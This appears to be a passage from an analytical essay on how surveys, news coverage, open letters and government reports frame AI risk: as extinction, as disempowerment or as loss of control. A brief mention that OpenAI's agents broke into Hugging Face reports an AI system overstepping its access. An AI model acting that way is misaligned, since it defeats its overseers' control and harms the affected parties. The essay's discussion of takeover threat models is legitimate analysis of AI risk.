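When the third survey came out in January 2024, many reports left out disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines as variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* mentions only extinction in its headline. The article itself refers to an "extinction-level event", which is vaguer but still suggests mass death. Jimmys Post's *There’s a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, apparently a copy of a New Scientist story, is more accurate in its text than in its headline. The text says that almost 58% of researchers saw a 5% chance of extinction "or other extremely bad AI-related outcomes". It omits "at least" before "5%", although the 58%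 includes everyone who answered 5% or more.

Other outlets kept more of the question. VentureBeat wrote of "human extinction or severe disempowerment". TIME (2024) wrote of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes", which keeps the comparison with extinction but does not mention disempowerment. IFLScience gave much of the original wording but called the 5% median the mean, when the mean was about three times as high.

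Grace's 2022 post shortened the phrase before journalists did. It called the result for the general version the "median chance of human extinction from AI in general" and put the full wording in a footnote. The same sentence used "x-risk" for the control version. One reader pointed out that both terms referred to the same outcome. The different medians hadn't surprised this reader before they checked the questions, presumably because existential risk covers more than extinction. The 2023 survey paper presents its results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", so a reporter who skimmed it could have made the mistake honestly.

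The *FAQ* later warned that describing the results as a "risk of extinction" can mislead if many respondents had something else in mind. It added that the two phrases might make people think of different causes, which would make the simplification worse than it first seems.

Some coverage of the fourth survey has been more careful. Portfolio notes that the numbers aren't the probability of human extinction, because the question also includes a lasting loss of human power on a comparable scale. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* also mentions both outcomes, but its word for the second is closer to "weakening". That differs from disempowerment, because a war or a plague could badly weaken humanity and still leave it in charge of itself.

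### Objections to the survey

Most published criticism of the surveys has been about who answers them and whether their guesses are reliable. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) was sceptical because only 15% of those invited took part. Researchers who didn't worry about AI might not have opened the survey, and they would probably have answered differently.

This kind of selection, in which a survey reaches mainly interested people, can lead to much higher answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, they answered an adapted version of the general question, which included an added remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded". Their median answer was in the 40–60% range, and their mean was 50.5%. Because the audience had chosen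 to attend and the question had been changed, the result is weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

AI Impacts has a fairly good reply. Its invitations don't mention risk, it usually pays respondents, and it sends many reminders. In 2023, about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so very few can have quit because they objected to the questions about extinction. The strongest evidence is that people who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. AI Impacts also found that some groups were less likely to respond, but this didn't always skew the results in the direction critics feared. For example, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part less often and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

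This makes it unlikely that the median came from people who were already strongly worried about AI. But it doesn't clarify what the answers mean, and it may make them harder to interpret, because people who can barely remember thinking about the subject are also the least likely to have considered whether they expect humanity to die out or to lose power.

Critics also say that AI researchers aren't good at forecasting. Grace and colleagues agree that expertise in AI doesn't make someone a skilled forecaster, and that respondents disagree so widely that many of them must be far from the truth. The *FAQ* instead defends the survey as a way to refute the frequent claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about an existential catastrophe, since even unreliable guesses are enough for that. The combined question works well for this purpose because a researcher who puts a 10% chance on either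 outcome happening is worried about something very serious.

A more technical objection is that people who answer "5%" may mean something far smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, found that college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when it first showed them examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated the finding, as far as Grace knows, and that a person who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. It also isn't clear that the lower answers are more accurate. Still, if the effect is real, the format of a question can matter far more than whether it mentions disempowerment.

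### Asking about deaths separately

The same institute has separated outcomes that AI Impacts combines. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts over several months and tried to change one another's minds. One set of questions asked about catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Another asked about extinction, which for this purpose included any fall in the population below 5,000. The medians for events caused by AI before 2100 were:

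| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |

The AI experts judged catastrophe four times as likely as extinction (12% versus 3%), and the superforecasters judged it between five and six times as likely. Someone reporting only "the risk of an AI disaster" could honestly give either figure for the experts.

The tournament's definitions are much easier to apply than "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", because anyone with reliable population figures could check whether they were met. But they count only deaths. If AI systems took permanent control of the world without killing anyone, neither event would have happened, although Carlsmith's fifth premise would be true. Subtracting the experts' 3% for extinction from AI Impacts' 5% for extinction or disempowerment doesn't give a 2% probability of disempowerment with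 survivors, because the groups, deadlines and methods were different. Medians can't be subtracted in this way even when everything else is the same.

In a 2024 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. When the institute asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a severe decline in human well-being, the medians were about 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptical group.

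The gap between the groups thus shrank from a factor of more than 160 to a factor of about 1.3. This change should not be attributed entirely to the broader outcome, because the period was also more than ten times as long, and some of the sceptics may have expected the danger to arrive later. Still, the result shows that someone who dismisses extinction this century can be far from optimistic about where AI will eventually lead.

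Public discussion often conflates extinction with other bad outcomes. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, asks whether AI will kill us all and presents the institute's surveys as the best available attempt to answer this. But the survey question it describes, from late spring 2026, was about AI killing at least 10% of the world's population, which could leave more than seven billion people alive.

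*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts from 37 countries, uses an even wider definition. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. This gives more information than a single probability, but the results still depend on where each level begins. The financial threshold for a catastrophe was $100 billion, a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

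NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the study's result as a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if the world doesn't introduce more safeguards, where catastrophic means more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A few lines earlier, the article quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who gives a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. Unlike Hinton's estimate, the experts' 10% in the study includes disasters that cause large financial losses but no deaths.

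## What public statements and official reports name as the outcome

Public statements usually name one outcome, although AI Impacts put extinction and disempowerment in the same survey question. In 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. In 2026, more than a thousand of those companies' employees signed a letter about systems that people might be unable to control. Official reports tend to start from loss of control and list extinction among its possible consequences.

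### A sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't mention takeover, disempowerment or loss of control.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) uses the word "disempowerment", but not in Carlsmith's sense of humanity permanently losing control of its future. Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, lists it with malicious use and misinformation as an immediate risk, and contrasts these with the risk that future AI systems could threaten human existence.

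The organisers gave several reasons for publishing the statement. According to its preamble, people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might "open up discussion" (quoted in DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). He also told the New York Times that the statement was short so that experts who disagreed on specifics could unite behind it (HOLO, *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*).

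These reasons explain why the statement is blunt and brief, but not why it names extinction rather than disempowerment, so any explanation of that is an inference. The most likely one is that extinction needs no definition, while a definition of disempowerment would have been longer than the statement itself. The organisers may not have seen this as a choice. Their launch post seems to treat existential risk and extinction as the same thing. Its title is *Statement on AI Extinction*, and in it they say they hope to bring "AI x-risk" further into the Overton window, the range of views people can express without seeming extreme.

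The statement also doesn't specify how extinction would happen. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, reports that Hendrycks described "numerous pathways" to disaster, including the use of AI to create biological weapons. Someone who thought an AI takeover impossible could still have signed out of fear of engineered viruses, so the signatures don't show how many people accepted the argument from instrumental convergence.

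### Two statements about control

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports developing it. The statement itself doesn't mention extinction, and it mentions control only as a condition for lifting the ban.

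The accompanying press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), goes further, listing concerns that begin with "economic displacement and disempowerment", continue through the loss of civil liberties and human control, and end with "even the possibility of human extinction". Disempowerment is again at the mild end of the list. Among the signatories, the computer scientist Stuart Russell refers to a significant chance of human extinction, while the actor Stephen Fry objects to a power that people "could neither understand nor control".

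Hardin doesn't explain why the statement itself doesn't name a disaster. One plausible reason is the range of people who signed it, among them Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and several evangelical leaders. They could agree on conditions for building superintelligence without agreeing on what would happen if someone built it too soon.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies say they see a real risk that AI development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools to use "if it ever becomes necessary". The letter doesn't specify what uncontrolled systems would do to people. Some signatories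 were less restrained in their personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks that leaving out the full extent of the existential threat was one of the letter's key moves, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. The letter gives no reason for its wording, so this is his inference. It is plausible, but the signatures provide little evidence for it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the computer scientist Dawn Song signed both the 2023 statement and the 2026 letter, so the word "extinction" had not deterred them. The letter attracted over 1,200 signatures and the statement about 350 at its launch, but these totals are hard to compare because the letter was for company employees, while many of the statement's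 signatories were professors.

Soares thought the letter was too soft. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares objects to the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because AI also has the potential to "wipe us out". He suspects that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's models breaking into other companies' computers, while signatories could privately mean machines that replace humanity.

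Yet Soares called the warning about understanding and control "Solid!". He rewrote another clause to make it stronger, saying that society needs the option to stop before automated AI research "accelerates out of control". His version doesn't mention extinction either. This is a notable concession to the other wording from a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though he still wanted the letter to be much franker about how likely disaster was.

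People at Anthropic also describe the risks of AI in different words. The opening of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists the risks as loss of control, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. The same month, Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at the company, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

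In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accuses AI executives of phrasing things "to sound sensible" in the press while expressing fear in private. That would explain this sort of difference, but outsiders can't check what he heard. A more innocent explanation is that an executive might be fairly confident that people could lose control of AI systems but much less sure what the systems would do next.

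Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, came closer than most to describing disempowerment. He warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI and wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He objects to AI systems running society, whether or not they would kill anyone.

### What official reports name

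Governments commissioned a series of scientific reports on AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The first, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), states that an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems "is not necessarily catastrophic".

The next edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), repeats the point with an analogy to computer viruses, which have long been able to spread almost irreversibly and in huge numbers without the internet collapsing. But it says the possible outcomes of losing control "include the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". Marginalisation is close to what Carlsmith means by disempowerment, and the report compares it with how human control of the environment has threatened other species. The report adds that researchers have described the routes from loss of control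 to catastrophe only "in broad strokes", and that AI could cause a catastrophe without any loss of control.

Both editions cite the 2023 extinction statement when discussing loss of control. The interim report notes that the statement doesn't explicitly mention loss of control. The 2025 edition omits this caveat and lists loss of control among the concerns that led people to sign. That may be true of many signatories, but the statement isn't evidence of it, because someone worried only about biological weapons could have signed it too.

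*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, and it too mentions extinction in that discussion. It covers threats to human autonomy in a separate chapter, among the systemic risks. It defines autonomy as an individual's ability to set goals and act on them, and some of its evidence concerns quite small effects. In one study, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after three months of working with AI. The report mentions that losses like this could accumulate across economic and political systems until they affected society as a whole, but calls this "highly speculative".

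This arrangement files the danger under malfunctions when AI systems escape control and under systemic risks when people gradually stop exercising control, although both are routes to the same outcome. A reader who wanted to know how likely humanity is to be disempowered would have to combine the two.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes loss of control among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models agree to assess. It describes this risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers can test for some of this before releasing a product, which probably helps explain the wording. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also has a section on "Loss-of-control risk assessment".

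| Document | Extinction | Loss of control | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's statement, 2023 | Named | Not named | Stated: to voice severe risks briefly. Inferred: extinction needs no definition |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Not in the statement itself, but named in the texts published with it | Control is a condition for lifting the ban | Inferred: a varied coalition could agree on it |
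| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Not named | Named | Inferred: people with different views of the risk could sign |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Named as a possible consequence | Named | Inferred: the reports summarise a range of scientific opinion |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Not in the definition | Named | Inferred: developers can assess it |

### The case for naming extinction

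Almost everyone agrees that the death of all living people would be terrible, so a statement about extinction doesn't depend on a theory about the value of the future. The word "extinction" is also hard to interpret as something milder. By contrast, Hendrycks and Hardin both use "disempowerment" for something near the mild end of a list of harms, and a politician could easily take it to mean unemployment.

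There is also an argument that preventing extinction should come before other priorities. One expert, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, complained that a survey about resilience seemed to assume that humans would go on existing. On this view, efforts at resilience are pointless if everyone dies. The expert refers to *Gradual Disempowerment* as "our work" and thinks humanity will more likely than not be disempowered *and* go extinct. Even someone who helped to popularise the idea of disempowerment may therefore prefer to warn of extinction. The argument about priorities is weaker for disempowerment, because people who had lost power could still benefit from resilience.

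A signatory of the 2023 statement later credited it with making existential risk from AI a respectable subject, and reported showing it in most talks to charities, business leaders and government officials. This is some evidence that the blunt approach worked, but it is an interested party's opinion, and we don't know what a statement about control would have achieved instead.

The main drawback of naming extinction is that the warning then depends on the claim that AI could kill everyone. A critic who agrees with the RAND researchers that killing every human would be immensely difficult can dismiss the statement without asking whether AI systems could take control. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war makes this easier, since most people who fear a nuclear war don't expect it to kill everyone. Extinction also has no smaller versions that regulators could learn from and use to adjust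 the rules.

### The case for naming loss of control

In a takeover that ends in extinction, people lose control before they die or at the same time, so preventing the loss of control would prevent the deaths too. A warning about losing control also covers takeovers that people survive. Someone can support that warning without deciding whether AI systems would want the Earth's resources or care slightly about people.

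People can also observe some losses of control and learn from them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the forecaster Peter Wildeford said, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, "It seems like we don't have full control over our AI systems." Developers could investigate that failure and regulators could write rules about it, even though it was not evidence either way about whether such systems would ever kill everyone.

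The phrase "loss of control" is too broad. It applies even when a company can't shut down one model but humanity still controls its future. The EU's definition concerns a model, and the comparison with computer viruses shows how harmless a loss of control on that scale could be. Carlsmith needs a separate premise to get from systems that escape correction to the disempowerment of nearly everyone, and readers of these documents have to supply that premise themselves.

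"Loss of control" can also make the danger sound like an ordinary engineering fault. This is part of Soares's complaint about *Pacing the Frontier*, which suggests that society may need time to develop "security measures". He thinks those words leave readers believing that normal techniques will be enough. A warning about losing control also leaves out cases in which control succeeds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by CBS News, warned that companies that did control superintelligent systems would create "the most intense concentration of power in human history". Most of humanity could then lose its power to the few people who control those systems.

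Speakers can avoid choosing between disempowerment and extinction by naming the loss of control and describing the result in general terms. Senator Bernie Sanders, citing Hinton, spoke of AI becoming independent of human control "with potentially catastrophic results". The word "catastrophic" commits him to much less than Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

### What polls can show about the wording

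The Future of Life Institute released a national poll with its 2025 statement. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the 95% is everyone outside that 5%, presumably including people with no opinion.

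The Center for AI Safety cited a different poll in 2023, in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. That wording covers both extinction and disempowerment. The two polls asked different questions more than two years apart, so they can't be used to compare these two outcomes.

A proper comparison would randomly assign people to read about either extinction or permanent loss of control, then ask how worried they were and which policies they supported. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers different versions of its question, but the versions differed only in the cause or time limit they gave. Every version combined the two outcomes, so the experiment can't show whether either outcome alone would have worried people more.
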